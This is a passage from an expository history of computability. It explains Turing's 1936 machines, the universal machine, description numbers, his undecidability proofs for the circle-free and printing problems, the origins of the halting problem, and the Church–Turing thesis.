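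Textbooks today prove the theorem with Robinson arithmetic in place of L. Robinson arithmetic also has finitely many axioms and no decision method, but it requires no λ-terms.

Church added in a footnote that the problem of deciding provability remains unsolvable even for formulas that begin with three "there is" quantifiers, continue with "for every" quantifiers and have no others. This follows from a method that Gödel had published in 1933 for translating every formula into one of this shape. In the 1920s, Bernays and Schönfinkel had found a method that decides satisfiability when the "there is" quantifiers come first. Negation turns each kind of quantifier into the other, so their method also decides validity when the "for every" quantifiers come first, which is the reverse of the order in Church's formulas.

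## What is a Turing machine, and what does the universal one do?

Alan Turing was 23 and a fellow of King's College, Cambridge, when he submitted his paper on the Entscheidungsproblem in May 1936. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, traces the work to a lecture on the foundations of mathematics that Max Newman gave in Cambridge in 1935. Turing had nearly finished when Church's main paper appeared. He began with a person calculating on paper, whereas Church had begun with a notation for functions.

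### Tape, states and table

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, compared this person to a machine with finitely many conditions, which he called m-configurations and later writers call states. An endless tape, the counterpart of paper, runs through the machine. It is divided into squares, each of which is blank or carries one symbol from a finite set. The machine scans one square at a time. Only its state and the symbol on that square, if there is one, determine its next move. It may print or erase a symbol there, shift one square to the left or right, and change its state. To support the claim that such steps are enough for any calculation by rule, Turing analyzed what human calculators do.

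Church introduced the name "Turing machine" in a 1937 review. Textbook machines today usually receive an input, stop, and leave an answer on the tape. Turing's own machines start with a blank tape and are meant to run forever, printing an endless row of 0s and 1s. Any other symbols they print are rough notes. Turing put the digits on alternate squares and the notes on the squares between, and allowed the machine to erase only the notes.

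His first example prints 0 1 0 1 0 1 and so on. It has four states, here a, b, c and d, and starts in state a:

| State | Scanned square | Operations | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | blank | print 0, move right | b |
| b | blank | move right | c |
| c | blank | print 1, move right | d |
| d | blank | move right | a |

These are its first five moves, with brackets around the scanned square and a low line for a blank one:

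```
start     state a    [_]
move 1    state b    0 [_]
move 2    state c    0 _ [_]
move 3    state d    0 _ 1 [_]
move 4    state a    0 _ 1 _ [_]
move 5    state b    0 _ 1 _ 0 [_]
```

After four moves the machine is back in state a on a blank square, so the pattern repeats forever. The state records whether a 0 or a 1 comes next. Turing pointed out that one state is enough if a line of the table may contain several moves. The one-state machine prints a 0 on a blank square. When it scans a 0, it moves two squares right and prints a 1, and when it scans a 1, it moves two squares right and prints a 0. The last digit on the tape now determines which digit comes next, as the state did before.

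The tape matters more in his next example, which prints 0 0 1 0 11 0 111 0 1111 and so on. The blocks of 1s grow without limit, so a machine that kept count of them in its states alone would eventually run out of states. Turing's machine has only five, because it counts by leaving marks on the tape:

| State | Scanned square | Operations | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | blank | print ə, right, print ə, right, print 0, right twice, print 0, left twice | o |
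| o | 1 | right, print x, left three times | o |
| o | 0 | none | q |
| q | 0 or 1 | right twice | q |
| q | blank | print 1, left | p |
| p | x | erase, right | q |
| p | ə | right | f |
| p | blank | left twice | p |
| f | any symbol | right twice | f |
| f | blank | print 0, left twice | o |

The sign ə marks the beginning of the tape. In state o the machine goes back through the last block and puts an x beside each 1. It then prints one 1 at the end, and another for each x, which it erases. When it finds no more x's, it prints a 0. Here it turns a block of one 1 into a block of two:

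```
ə ə 0 _ 0 _ 1 _ 0                   the last block is a single 1
ə ə 0 _ 0 _ 1 x 0                   the machine marks it
ə ə 0 _ 0 _ 1 x 0 _ 1               it prints one 1
ə ə 0 _ 0 _ 1 _ 0 _ 1 _ 1           it erases the x and prints another 1
ə ə 0 _ 0 _ 1 _ 0 _ 1 _ 1 _ 0       it finds no x and prints 0
```

An endless row of digits can also represent a function on the whole numbers. Turing took the value at n to be the number of 1s between the nth 0 and the next 0. In the row above, these values are 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, so this machine calculates n − 1, the function Kleene had struggled to define in the λ-calculus.

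### Turning a table into a number

Turing rewrote each table as a string of letters. One first breaks the operations up so that each line prints one symbol and makes at most one move. (A line that prints nothing "prints" the symbol already there.) Each line then has five parts: the state, the scanned symbol, the symbol to print, the move, and the next state. The move is R, L or N, for right, left or none. State number i becomes D followed by i copies of A. A blank becomes D, the digit 0 becomes DC and the digit 1 becomes DCC, and further symbols get more Cs. The four lines of the first machine become its standard description:

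```
DADDCRDAA; DAADDRDAAA; DAAADDCCRDAAAA; DAAAADDRDA;
```

Replacing A, C, D, L, R, N and the semicolon with the digits 1 to 7 gives a description number for the machine:

```
31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317
```

To get the table back, one cuts the number after each 7 and then before each 3. The third piece is 311133225311117:

| Digits | 3111 | 3 | 322 | 5 | 31111 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
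| Letters | DAAA | D | DCC | R | DAAAA | ; |
| Meaning | in state 3 | on a blank square | print 1 | move right | go to state 4 | end |

This is the third line of the table, with c as state 3 and d as state 4.

Like a Gödel number, a description number lets one recover exactly what it encodes, but without factorising into primes. A machine has many description numbers, since one can list its instructions in any order or add useless ones. Turing gave a second number for the same machine by adding an instruction for scanning a 0 in state 1, which never happens. Most whole numbers, such as 8, describe no machine at all.

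### Computable numbers

Turing called a machine circular if it prints only finitely many digits, and circle-free otherwise. A circular machine may reach a state and symbol for which its table has no instruction, or it may keep moving forever without printing another 0 or 1. Despite the name, it need not repeat itself in a loop. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing Prove the Undecidability of the Halting Problem?*, describe a program that prints a digit each time it finds a new pair of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. If there are only finitely many such pairs, the program is circular, even though it keeps trying larger numbers forever.

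A sequence of 0s and 1s is computable if some circle-free machine prints it, starting with a blank tape. Copeland explains that the tape must be blank because otherwise any sequence could already be on it, and a machine that only moved along the tape would count as computing that sequence.

Putting "0." in front of a sequence turns it into a number in binary notation, and a number is computable if it differs by a whole number from one that a circle-free machine prints. Turing's first machine computes 0.010101…, which is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, or 1/3. (Copeland's guide mistakenly gives 0.3636….) The computable numbers also include π, e and all real solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. For π, Turing used the series 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …). Stopping after any term leaves an error smaller than the next term, so one can work out beforehand how many terms a given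 accuracy requires, and a finite table is enough to determine all of π's infinitely many digits.

The computable sequences can be listed. At least one circle-free machine produces each sequence, each such machine has a description number, and no number describes two different machines. If we take the whole numbers in order and keep those that describe circle-free machines, the corresponding sequences form a list that contains every computable sequence. No list contains every sequence of 0s and 1s, so some sequences, and hence some numbers, are not computable. Writing out the list of computable sequences would require recognising which numbers describe circle-free machines, and Turing's undecidability proof starts from that difficulty.

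### The trouble with digits

Defining a number by its digits makes it hard to calculate with. Suppose that two machines have printed 0.22222 and 0.77777 so far, in ordinary decimal notation, and that a third machine has to print the sum:

```
    0.22222…
  + 0.77777…
  ----------
    0.99999…   or   1.00000…
```

As long as each pair of digits adds up to 9, the third machine cannot safely print even the first digit of the sum. If the first pair with a different total adds up to more than 9, a 1 carries all the way back and the sum begins 1.0. If that pair adds up to less than 9, the sum begins 0.9. The machine may have to wait forever for such a pair.

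Hamkins and Nenu show that no other method of adding avoids this. For any method, one can write a program that prints 0.777… while it runs the method on its own instructions and the instructions for printing 0.222…. (A theorem of Kleene's allows a program to use its own instructions.) If the method begins the sum with 0.9, the program switches to printing 8s, which push the sum above 1. If the method begins with 1.0, the program switches to 0s, which leave the sum below 1. The sum of two computable numbers is always computable, because whichever case holds, some machine prints the right digits. But no general method can find that machine when given the two machines that print the numbers being added.

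Turing noticed the underlying difficulty in a correction he published in 1937, although his example did not involve addition. If a rule gives fractions that close in on a number from above and below, some machine must print the number's digits, but there is no general method for finding that machine from the rule. To show this, Turing took an arbitrary machine N and a number that is exactly 1/2 if N never prints a 0, and 1/2 − 1/2ᵐ⁺³ if N first prints a 0 at step m. One can approximate this number as closely as one likes by running N for long enough. In binary, 1/2 is 0.1000… (Turing excluded the alternative form 0.0111…), while the numbers just below it begin with 0.0. We could therefore tell from the first digit whether N ever prints a 0, and Turing had proved that no machine can determine this for every N.

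Euler's constant, about 0.5772, caused the same problem. It is the limit of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n minus the natural logarithm of n. Nobody knew at the time whether it was a fraction whose denominator is a power of 2. If it was, approximations alone might never determine one of its digits. Turing could therefore prove that some machine computes Euler's constant, but he could not describe one.

He fixed this by changing what the digits stand for, using an idea of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. After an opening group of digits that gives a whole number, a 1 in place r adds (2/3)ʳ and a 0 subtracts it. The later digits together can add or subtract up to twice that amount, so near the borderline either digit will work, and a rough approximation of the number is enough to choose one.

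Mathematicians now usually define a computable number as one for which a machine can produce, for each n, a fraction within 1/2ⁿ of it. This makes addition easy, because a machine can find a sum to within 1/2ⁿ by adding two fractions, each within 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ of one of the numbers. As Hamkins and Nenu point out, the same numbers are computable under this definition and Turing's, and only the way a program represents them differs.

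### The universal machine

A machine's standard description is a string of symbols that encodes its instructions, so another machine's tape can hold them. Turing designed a machine, now called the universal Turing machine, that prints the same digits as any machine M when given M's standard description.

Its tape begins with M's description, followed by a double colon. To the right of this, the universal machine writes one record after another of M's situation. Each record gives the symbols on M's tape, with M's state just before the scanned symbol. If M is the machine that prints 0 1 0 1, the first four records are:

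| M's moves so far | Record | Record in code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a _ | DAD |
| 1 | 0 b _ | DCDAAD |
| 2 | 0 _ c _ | DCDDAAAD |
| 3 | 0 _ 1 d _ | DCDDCCDAAAAD |

The universal machine repeats one cycle, each time adding a record. This is how it gets from DCDAAD to DCDDAAAD:

1. It finds the state in the latest record, DAA, and the symbol after it, D, and marks both.
2. It goes through M's instructions, starting with the last, and compares the first two parts of each with the marked letters, one letter at a time. The instruction DAADDRDAAA matches.
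3. It marks the rest of this instruction: leave the square blank (D), move right (R) and go into state DAAA.
4. If the instruction prints a 0 or a 1, the universal machine prints that digit separately, as part of its own output. This one does not.
5. It writes the new record. It copies the part of M's tape that has not changed, DC, and adds the symbol D for the square that M is leaving, the new state DAAA, and a D for the blank square that M has reached. Then it erases its marks.

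If M moves left, the new state goes before the symbol to the left of the square M is leaving. Turing built the whole table out of reusable parts, which programmers now call subroutines. For example, one part finds the first x on the tape, another copies marked symbols to the end, and another compares two marked strings.

The universal machine has a fixed number of states and symbols, yet it can imitate machines with far more of both because it encodes their states and symbols as strings of its own symbols. For example, the fiftieth state of the imitated machine M is written as D followed by fifty As.

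The published table contained mistakes. In 1947 the American logician Emil Post supplied a missing line, which adds a D when M reaches a blank square beyond the end of the record. Copeland also prints an account by Donald Davies, who worked with Turing at the National Physical Laboratory in London and found several programming errors the same year, including a loop that led back to the wrong place. Turing was annoyed and replied that the design was right in principle. He was correct, and almost fifty years later Davies ran a corrected and simplified version in simulation.

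### Did the universal machine lead to the computer?

A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, as the universal machine does. Engineers began to design electronic ones in the mid-1940s, and historians disagree about how much these designs owed to Turing's paper. Copeland traces them directly to the paper, as does Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges in some of his writings. Newman recalled that Turing wanted from the start to build a universal machine. The physicist Stanley Frankel wrote in 1972 that von Neumann, whose 1945 design was widely influential, had urged him to study the paper and had credited Turing with the fundamental idea. In 1947 Turing described digital computers as "practical versions of the universal machine".

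Corry, in *Turing's Pre-War Analog Computers*, objects that such testimony is mostly retrospective, and that neither von Neumann nor Turing mentioned the universal machine in their 1945 proposals. Before the war Turing had worked on an electric multiplier and an analogue machine for a problem about prime numbers, and neither device used the idea. In a note from about 1945, he wrote that the tape of his 1936 machine was impractical because the time needed to reach an item grew with the amount stored.

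Engineers also had their own reasons for storing programs. Copeland reports that Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, who led the construction of the ENIAC computer, had the idea before von Neumann joined them in 1944, because reading instructions from a slower source would have left the fast electronics idle. In a 1946 letter, von Neumann credited Turing with showing that one fixed machine can be universal, which the engineers' reasons did not establish. But the evidence does not show that the first designs came directly from Turing's paper.

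### Programs as data

The important point for logic was that machines work on strings and numbers, and a machine's own instructions can be written as a string or a number. Turing coded machines as numbers, much as Gödel had coded formulas and proofs. Whether a machine ever prints a 0 then becomes a question about its description number, and one can ask whether any machine answers this question correctly for every such number. Any machine proposed for the task has a description number too, so one can ask what it does when given its own.

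The universal machine also makes it possible to calculate along a diagonal. Cantor's argument requires only that a list exists. The universal machine can take any description number on the list and simulate that machine until it has printed as many digits as needed, provided that the digits appear. The result can then be used in a further calculation. Kleene's formula U(μy T(e, x, y)) does the same for recursive functions. If e is an input as well as x, this one function calculates the values of all the others.

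Finally, the universal machine lets us turn a question about all machines into a question about one. If we had a method for predicting from the universal machine's starting tape whether it will ever print a 0 as output, we could use it to predict the same for any machine by putting that machine's description on the tape.

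## How did Turing prove that no machine can decide logic?

Turing first showed that no machine can tell which machines are circle-free, meaning that they print digits forever. He used this to show that no machine can tell which machines ever print a 0. Finally, for each machine he wrote a formula of first-order logic that is provable exactly if the machine ever prints a 0, so a machine that could decide provability could also tell which machines print a 0. Textbooks today usually start from the halting problem, which does not appear in Turing's paper.

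### The circle-free problem

Turing began with an argument that seems to refute his own claim that one can list the computable sequences. Changing every digit along the diagonal of such a list, as in Cantor's argument, produces a sequence, β, that is not on the list. If β is computable, the list is incomplete.

The mistake is to assume that β is computable. Computing its nth digit requires finding the nth circle-free machine, running it until it has printed n digits, and changing the last one. The universal machine can run it, and a circle-free machine always reaches its nth digit. The only doubtful step is telling which machines are circle-free. If a machine could do that, β would be computable and the contradiction would follow, so no machine can tell which machines are circle-free.

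Hamkins and Nenu report the philosopher Peter Millican's suggestion that Richard's paradox about definable numbers led Turing to this proof. In a footnote, Turing cited two pages of a mathematics textbook that discuss the paradox, which Kleene and Rosser had used against Church's logic. Replacing "definable in English" with "computable" turns the paradox into a proof that a certain machine cannot exist.

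Turing thought this proof sound but feared that readers might feel "there must be something wrong", so he gave a second one that shows where the calculation breaks down. Suppose that a machine D can determine whether any given description number belongs to a circle-free machine. Combining D with the universal machine gives a machine H, which runs D on 1, 2, 3 and so on. When D identifies the nth circle-free machine, H simulates that machine as far as its nth digit and prints that digit unchanged.

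Real description numbers are enormous, so suppose for illustration that the first three circle-free machines have the numbers 4, 9 and 12, and that 12 is H itself:

| Number | D's report | What H has to print |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | not circle-free | nothing |
| 4 | circle-free | the 1st digit of machine 4 |
| 5 to 8 | not circle-free | nothing |
| 9 | circle-free | the 2nd digit of machine 9 |
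| 10 and 11 | not circle-free | nothing |
| 12 | circle-free | the 3rd digit of machine 12, which is H |

H must be circle-free, because D always produces an answer, each simulation of a circle-free machine reaches the digit it needs, and there are infinitely many circle-free machines. D must therefore report that 12 is circle-free, and H has to find the third digit of its own output. It simulates itself from the beginning and obtains the first two digits. The simulated H then reaches the number 12 and starts to simulate itself from the beginning, and so on. H never prints a third digit, because its only instruction for finding that digit is to find the third digit that H prints. So H is circular, which is a contradiction. Every part of H other than D can be built, so D cannot exist.

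The proof also gives a number that has an exact definition but is not computable. Its nth digit is 1 if n describes a circle-free machine and 0 if not. Turing noted that it might still be possible to calculate any given number of its digits, but that one would repeatedly need an essentially new method to find more.

### The printing problem

Turing could not use the circle-free problem directly for logic, because a formal proof is finite. It can describe the finitely many steps a machine takes to print a 0, but not infinitely many steps. He therefore needed a question for which a finite run of the machine can confirm a yes answer.

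Suppose that a machine E can tell, from any machine's description, whether that machine ever prints a 0. For any machine M, let M₁ be a machine that does the same as M but prints another symbol, here x, in place of the first 0. M₂ replaces the first two 0s, M₃ the first three, and so on. If M prints exactly two 0s, the series begins like this:

| Machine | Output | Does it ever print 0? |
|---|---|---|
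| M | 0 1 0 1 1 1 … | yes |
| M₁ | x 1 0 1 1 1 … | yes |
| M₂ | x 1 x 1 1 1 … | no |

Let G be a machine that writes down the descriptions of M, M₁, M₂ and so on, runs E on each, and prints a 0 whenever E reports that one of them never prints a 0. In the example, G prints a 0 when it gets to M₂. If M prints infinitely many 0s, so does every machine in the series, and G never prints a 0. Running E on G therefore shows whether M prints infinitely many 0s. The same procedure works for 1s. A machine is circle-free exactly if it prints infinitely many 0s or infinitely many 1s, so a machine could use E to recognise the circle-free machines. Since no machine can do that, E does not exist.

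This argument is not a reduction in the usual sense. A reduction would need a computable rule that turns each machine M into a machine M* whose printing determines whether M is circle-free, and the rule would have to work whether or not the printing problem is solvable. Turing's G cannot be built without E, the machine assumed to solve that problem. Post pointed this out in a footnote in 1947.

No reduction is possible here. Suppose that M is circle-free exactly if M* prints a 0. One could run all the machines M* side by side, a few steps of each at a time, and write down M whenever M* prints a 0. This would list exactly the circle-free machines. Changing the digits along the diagonal of their sequences would then give a computable sequence that no circle-free machine prints, a contradiction.

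Suppose instead that M is circle-free exactly if M* never prints a 0. Take any machine N, and let M be a machine that prints no digits until N prints a 0 and then prints 1s forever. If N never prints a 0, M is circular, so M* prints a 0. Running N and M* side by side until one of them prints a 0 would therefore solve the printing problem for N.

### From a machine to a formula

For the last step, Turing described a machine's whole history in first-order logic. The numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on serve both as moments in time and as squares of the tape. With simpler names than Turing's, the predicates for his first machine, which prints 0 1 0 1 and so on, are:

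| Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Next(x, y) | y comes directly after x |
| A(t), B(t), C(t), D(t) | at time t the machine is in state a, b, c or d |
| Scan(t, y) | at time t the machine scans square y |
| Blank(t, y), Zero(t, y), One(t, y) | at time t square y is blank, carries a 0, or carries a 1 |

One premise states that every number has a next one. Another describes the start:

```
A(0) ∧ Scan(0, 0) ∧ ∀y Blank(0, y)
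```

Each line of the machine's table becomes a further premise. In state a on a blank square, for example, the machine prints 0, moves right and goes into state b. The premise for this line is that, for all t, t′, y and y′:

```
if     A(t), Scan(t, y), Blank(t, y), Next(t, t′) and Next(y, y′)
then   B(t′), Scan(t′, y′), Zero(t′, y),
       and every square other than y keeps its symbol
```

Turing joined all the premises with "and" and replaced the name 0 with a variable preceded by "there is". His formula for the machine M, Un(M), is an implication from these premises to ∃t∃y Zero(t, y), which means that M prints a 0 at some time on some square.

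If M prints a 0, logic proves Un(M). The proof follows the machine one move at a time. Turing's first machine prints a 0 at once, so a longer example is the proof that it prints a 1, which has One instead of Zero in the conclusion:

| Time | State | Scanned square | Square 0 | Square 2 | Premise used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | 0 | blank | blank | the start |
| 1 | b | 1 | 0 | blank | line a |
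| 2 | c | 2 | 0 | blank | line b |
| 3 | d | 3 | 0 | 1 | line c |

Each row follows from the one before it and a premise. The last row gives One(3, 2), and therefore ∃t∃y One(t, y). The same reasoning works for any machine and any number of moves.

Conversely, if logic proves Un(M), then M prints a 0. A provable formula is true under every interpretation, including the one in which the predicates describe what M does. Under that interpretation the premises of Un(M) are true, so its conclusion, that M prints a 0, is also true. This half of the argument relies only on the rules of logic preserving truth, not on Gödel's completeness theorem.

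A machine that could decide provability would therefore solve the printing problem, since one could give it Un(M) for any M. So no machine can decide which formulas of first-order logic are provable. Turing concluded that the Entscheidungsproblem has no solution. This conclusion also requires the claim that a machine can carry out every effective method, which he argued for separately.

Bernays, who had corrected Church's proof, found mistakes in Turing's too. In the published formula for a line of the table, the clause about the other squares was wrong. For a machine that prints a 0 on a blank square, it implied that all the other blank squares also turn into 0s. The premises also did not guarantee that different numbers stand for different squares. In the table above, the machine prints a 1 at time 3 only because square 2 is still blank. Proving that it is blank requires knowing that square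 2 is not square 0, where the machine has already printed a 0. In his 1937 correction, Turing rewrote the clause and added a predicate for "x precedes y", with axioms for it.

He also showed that one can write the corrected formula with all its quantifiers in front, in the order ∀∃∀∃∃∃∃. So no machine can decide provability even for formulas with this quantifier order.

### The halting problem

Modern machines, unlike Turing's, are meant to stop. The halting problem is to tell, for any program and any input, whether the program ever stops. Suppose that a program called halts(p, x) always answers this correctly for program p and input x. One can then write another program, q, whose input is the text of a program:

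```
q(p):   if halts(p, p) gives "yes", loop forever
        if halts(p, p) gives "no", stop
```

Suppose q runs on its own text. If q stops on this input, halts(q, q) gives "yes", so q loops forever. If q does not stop, halts(q, q) gives "no", so q stops. Both cases are contradictory, so halts cannot exist. This is a diagonal argument, because q behaves differently from each program p when the input is p itself.

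For any program proposed as a solution, the argument also gives a specific case where it fails. If we build q from that program, the program will give a wrong answer, or no answer, about q running on q.

Many cases of the problem are easy. If a program stops, running it will eventually show that. Hamkins and Nenu point out that one can also recognise a program caught in an exact loop, because its state and tape will be the same as at an earlier moment. The hard cases are programs that run forever without entering such a loop.

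Stopping, printing a 0 and being circle-free are different properties, as four small programs from Lucas (2021), in *The origins of the halting problem*, show:

| Program | Stops? | Prints 0? | Circle-free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | yes | no | no |
| Print # forever | no | no | no |
| Print 0 once, then loop | no | yes | no |
| Print 0 forever | no | yes | yes |

The halting and printing problems are nevertheless equally hard, because each reduces to the other. To turn a halting question into a printing question, one changes the program so that it prints a special symbol just before it stops and at no other time. To turn a printing question into a halting question, one changes the program so that it stops when it is about to print a 0 and otherwise runs forever.

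The short proof also works for the problem of whether a program ever prints a 0. Let q be a program that prints a 0 exactly if its input p, run on p, never prints a 0. Running q on itself gives the same contradiction, so Turing could have avoided the circle-free problem.

### Why the circle-free problem is harder

The two properties that Turing studied correspond to statements of different forms:

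```
M prints a 0:        there is a step t at which M prints a 0
M is circle-free:    for every n there is a step t
                     by which M has printed n digits
```

If M prints a 0, running it long enough will confirm this. No finite run can confirm that M is circle-free, because a machine that has printed a million digits may never print another. A finite run also can't show in general that M is circular, because a machine that has printed nothing for a long time may start again.

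Goldbach's conjecture is false if and only if a certain machine ever prints a given symbol, and infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2 if and only if another machine is circle-free. Hamkins and Nenu show that every statement of the form "for every n there is a k such that a condition holds" translates into a question about whether a machine is circle-free, provided a finite calculation can check the condition. The machine takes n = 0, 1, 2 and so on in turn, searches for a suitable k, and prints a digit each time it finds one.

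We can compare two unsolvable problems by asking whether a solution to one would help solve the other. For this purpose, Turing's doctoral thesis introduced the oracle, which supplies the right answers to some unsolvable problem. With an oracle for the halting problem, we can ask whether a machine ever prints at least one digit, at least two, and so on. If the machine is circular, some answer will be no, but if it is circle-free, every answer will be yes and we can never rule out a later no.

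No cleverer use of the oracle would let a program recognise circle-free machines. Programs that consult the oracle have a halting problem of their own, which none of them can solve, because the short proof still works when q can consult the oracle too. Such a program stops if there is a finite record of its run in which all the oracle's answers are correct. An answer of "this never stops" is correct if, for every number of steps, the program it refers to is still running. So "the program stops" has the form "there is … for every …", and its negation has the form "for every … there is …", which can be translated into the question of whether some machine is circle-free. A program that used the oracle to recognise circle-free machines would therefore solve the halting problem for programs with the oracle, which is impossible.

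Post wrote in 1947 that the circle-free problem was "almost surely" harder than the printing problem. Lucas, who knew of no formal proof in the literature, published one in 2021. He showed that the circle-free problem is exactly as hard as the halting problem for programs with a halting oracle.

Proving a harder problem undecidable is a weaker result, so Turing's theorem about printing is stronger than his theorem about circle-free machines. Hamkins and Nenu note that a small change to his diagonal argument would have given the stronger result directly. Calculating the nth digit of β requires only a machine that prints at least n digits, even if it later stops printing. One can therefore go through the machines in order and keep the next one that prints at least n digits. The list will contain some circular machines, but it will also contain every circle-free one, which is all the argument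 requires. It follows that no machine can decide whether a given machine prints at least n digits, a problem exactly as hard as the halting problem.

### Who proved that the halting problem is undecidable?

The word "halt" does not occur in Turing's 1936 paper, and its machines are meant to run forever, though many textbooks credit the paper with the halting problem. Petzold (2007), in *Turing and the Halting Problem*, calls the association an anachronism. By his account, Kleene redesigned the machines to calculate one value of a function and then stop, in lectures he gave at the University of Wisconsin from 1941. Kleene's 1952 textbook *Introduction to Metamathematics* gives a self-referential proof that no algorithm can tell whether any given machine eventually stops.

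The name "halting problem" came from Davis, who thought he had first used it in lectures in 1952. In his 1958 book *Computability and Unsolvability*, he proved that there is a single machine whose halting problem is unsolvable. A universal machine is an example, because it can reproduce the behaviour of all the others. Lucas found the name in print in 1957, in lecture notes by the American logician Hartley Rogers, who had seen Davis's manuscript. Rogers wrote, wrongly, that Turing himself had used the term. In his book, Davis credits Turing with first proving "essentially these problems" unsolvable, and Lucas thinks this helped to spread the attribution of the halting problem to Turing.

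The British computer scientist Christopher Strachey brought the proof to programmers in 1965, in a letter to *The Computer Journal*. He supposed that a function T gives "true" for every program that terminates and "false" for every other, and wrote a program P that loops if T gives "true" for P and otherwise ends. T is wrong about P in either case, so he concluded that T cannot exist. E. G. Daylight, who has published extracts from the exchange, agrees with a reader, H. G. ApSimon, who objected that T does exist, because every program either terminates or does not. The contradiction shows instead that no program can calculate T.

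Strachey wrote that he had never seen a proof in print. He said Turing had told him one in a railway carriage in 1953, but he had forgotten the details. Lucas takes this as a sign that neither man thought the 1936 paper contained the proof. Strachey's account also suggests that Turing knew a proof by 1953, though Kleene's had appeared the year before.

Copeland says that Davis named the halting problem and was apparently the first to state it, while Lucas says Kleene stated it first. Both deny that Turing stated or proved the halting theorem in 1936. Hamkins and Nenu agree, although Hamkins had credited Turing in his own 2021 book. They suspect that some readers take "circular" to mean "never stops", and so mistake the circle-free problem for the halting problem.

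They still think it fair to say that Turing "essentially proved" the theorem. Mathematicians often credit people with results that follow easily from their work. Gödel, for example, gets credit for versions of his incompleteness theorem that do not assume ω-consistency, although Rosser removed that assumption. Lucas objects that halting and printing are conceptually different, and that for some machines the printing question is easy and the halting question is not. That is true of particular machines, but a trivial change to a program turns either question into the other. Turing proved the printing problem undecidable, so qualified credit seems right, provided nobody also attributes the short proof with q to him.

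## Do these definitions capture everything that can be calculated?

Church proved that no recursive function solves the Entscheidungsproblem, and Turing proved that none of his machines does. To conclude that no effective method can solve it, both needed the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that every function calculable by an effective method is computable by a Turing machine. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living, and the thesis is about what such a person could calculate by following rules, given unlimited time and paper.

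Conversely, every function computable by a Turing machine is effectively calculable, because a machine's table is a finite list of exact instructions that a person can carry out with pencil and paper. Church anticipated an objection to his own version of the converse. The equations for a recursive function must yield a value for every input, but if the proof that they do is not constructive, some readers would deny that the equations provide a method. He replied that such readers should interpret the definition constructively, and left them to decide what counts as constructive.

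Under the thesis, a function is computable if a method for computing it exists, even if nobody knows the method. One example is the function that returns 1 for every input if Goldbach's conjecture is true and 0 for every input if it is false. This function is computable because one of two very simple machines computes it, even though we don't know which.

### Different definitions, one class of functions

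Church's first evidence for his proposal was that the λ-definable functions and the recursive functions are the same. Turing's machines soon provided a third equivalent definition. An appendix to *On Computable Numbers* (Turing, 1936), dated 28 August, outlines a proof that λ-terms and the machines produce the same sequences of digits.

Suppose a λ-term M gives the digits of a sequence, so that M(n) converts into the numeral 2 if the nth digit is 1, and into the numeral 1 if it is 0. (Church had no numeral for zero.) A machine can print the sequence by writing down M(1), listing everything it converts into, and comparing each item with the numerals 1 and 2. One of them must eventually turn up. The machine then prints the corresponding digit and goes on to M(2).

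For the other direction, Turing coded a machine's whole situation (its state, its tape and the scanned square) as one number. The machine's table determines the next code from the present one, and this rule is simple enough for a λ-term, A, to express. Church's numeral n applies a function n times. If r is the code of the starting situation, n(A, r) therefore reduces to the code of the situation after n moves, so one short term reproduces the entire run. Another term compares the situations before and after a move and gives 1 if the machine printed a 0, 2 if it printed a 1, and 3 otherwise. For Turing's first machine, which prints 0 1 0 1 and so on, the values are:

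| Move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit printed | 0 | none | 1 | none | 0 |
| Value of the term | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

A search term like Kleene's finds the second digit by looking for the second move whose value is not 3. This is move 3, and its value, 2, stands for the digit 1.

The following year Turing (1937), in *Computability and λ-definability*, completed the proof that all three definitions are equivalent. He proved that a Turing machine can compute every λ-definable function, and that every function such a machine can compute is general recursive. Kleene had already proved that every general recursive function is λ-definable. For the first step, Turing used the version of the λ-calculus in which terms may discard their inputs, because it made the proof easier. His proof therefore also showed that this freedom adds no new functions. The second step uses the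 coding of situations again. Recursion gives the code after any number of moves, and the only unlimited search is for the move at which the required digit appears.

Meanwhile Post had arrived at nearly the same machine by himself. Post (1936), in *Finite Combinatory Processes*, described a worker who moves along an endless row of boxes, each of which is empty or contains a stroke. The worker can mark an empty box, erase a mark, move one box to the right or left, and check whether the present box has a mark. A numbered list of directions tells the worker which of these to do and which direction to follow next. A number n is a row of n strokes to the right of the starting box. These directions, written in Post's form, add 1:

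```
1.  Move right.  Go to 2.
2.  Is the box marked?   Yes: go to 1.   No: go to 3.
3.  Mark the box.  Go to 4.
4.  Move left.  Go to 5.
5.  Is the box marked?   Yes: go to 4.   No: go to 6.
6.  Stop.
```

If n is 2, the worker passes two strokes, adds a third and walks back to the starting box. The number of the current direction corresponds to a Turing machine's state. Post submitted his paper about five months after Turing, and the journal's editor added a note that Post had written it independently of Turing's.

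Post's three-page paper contains no universal machine and no unsolvable problem, but he had come close to both more than ten years earlier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explained this in an account written in about 1941 but not published until 1965. In the early 1920s he had studied what he called normal systems, whose rules remove a fixed group of letters from the front of a string and add another group at the end. For example, a rule that removes ab and adds c turns abba into bac. Post devised one normal system that, in a way, contains all the others, and later said that it corresponded to Turing's universal machine. He also argued that no method decides which strings such systems produce, though he seems not to have extended this to first-order logic.

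Later definitions also gave the same class of functions. In 1951 the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov based his on rules for rewriting strings, and in 1963 John Shepherdson and Howard Sturgis based theirs on machines that store whole numbers in registers.

This agreement has impressed most logicians, but it is not conclusive. Equivalent definitions could all fail to capture calculability, and Georg Kreisel asked in 1965 what excludes "a systematic error". Nahum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich also call the argument weak. They point to the primitive recursive functions, which might have seemed to include every calculable function until Ackermann proved otherwise.

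That comparison also supports the thesis, because the diagonal argument produces a calculable function that is not primitive recursive, but does not produce one that is not computable. But Turing's student Robin Gandy pointed out that some genius might one day find "an entirely new sort of calculation". Addressing that possibility requires examining what calculating consists of.

### Turing's human calculator

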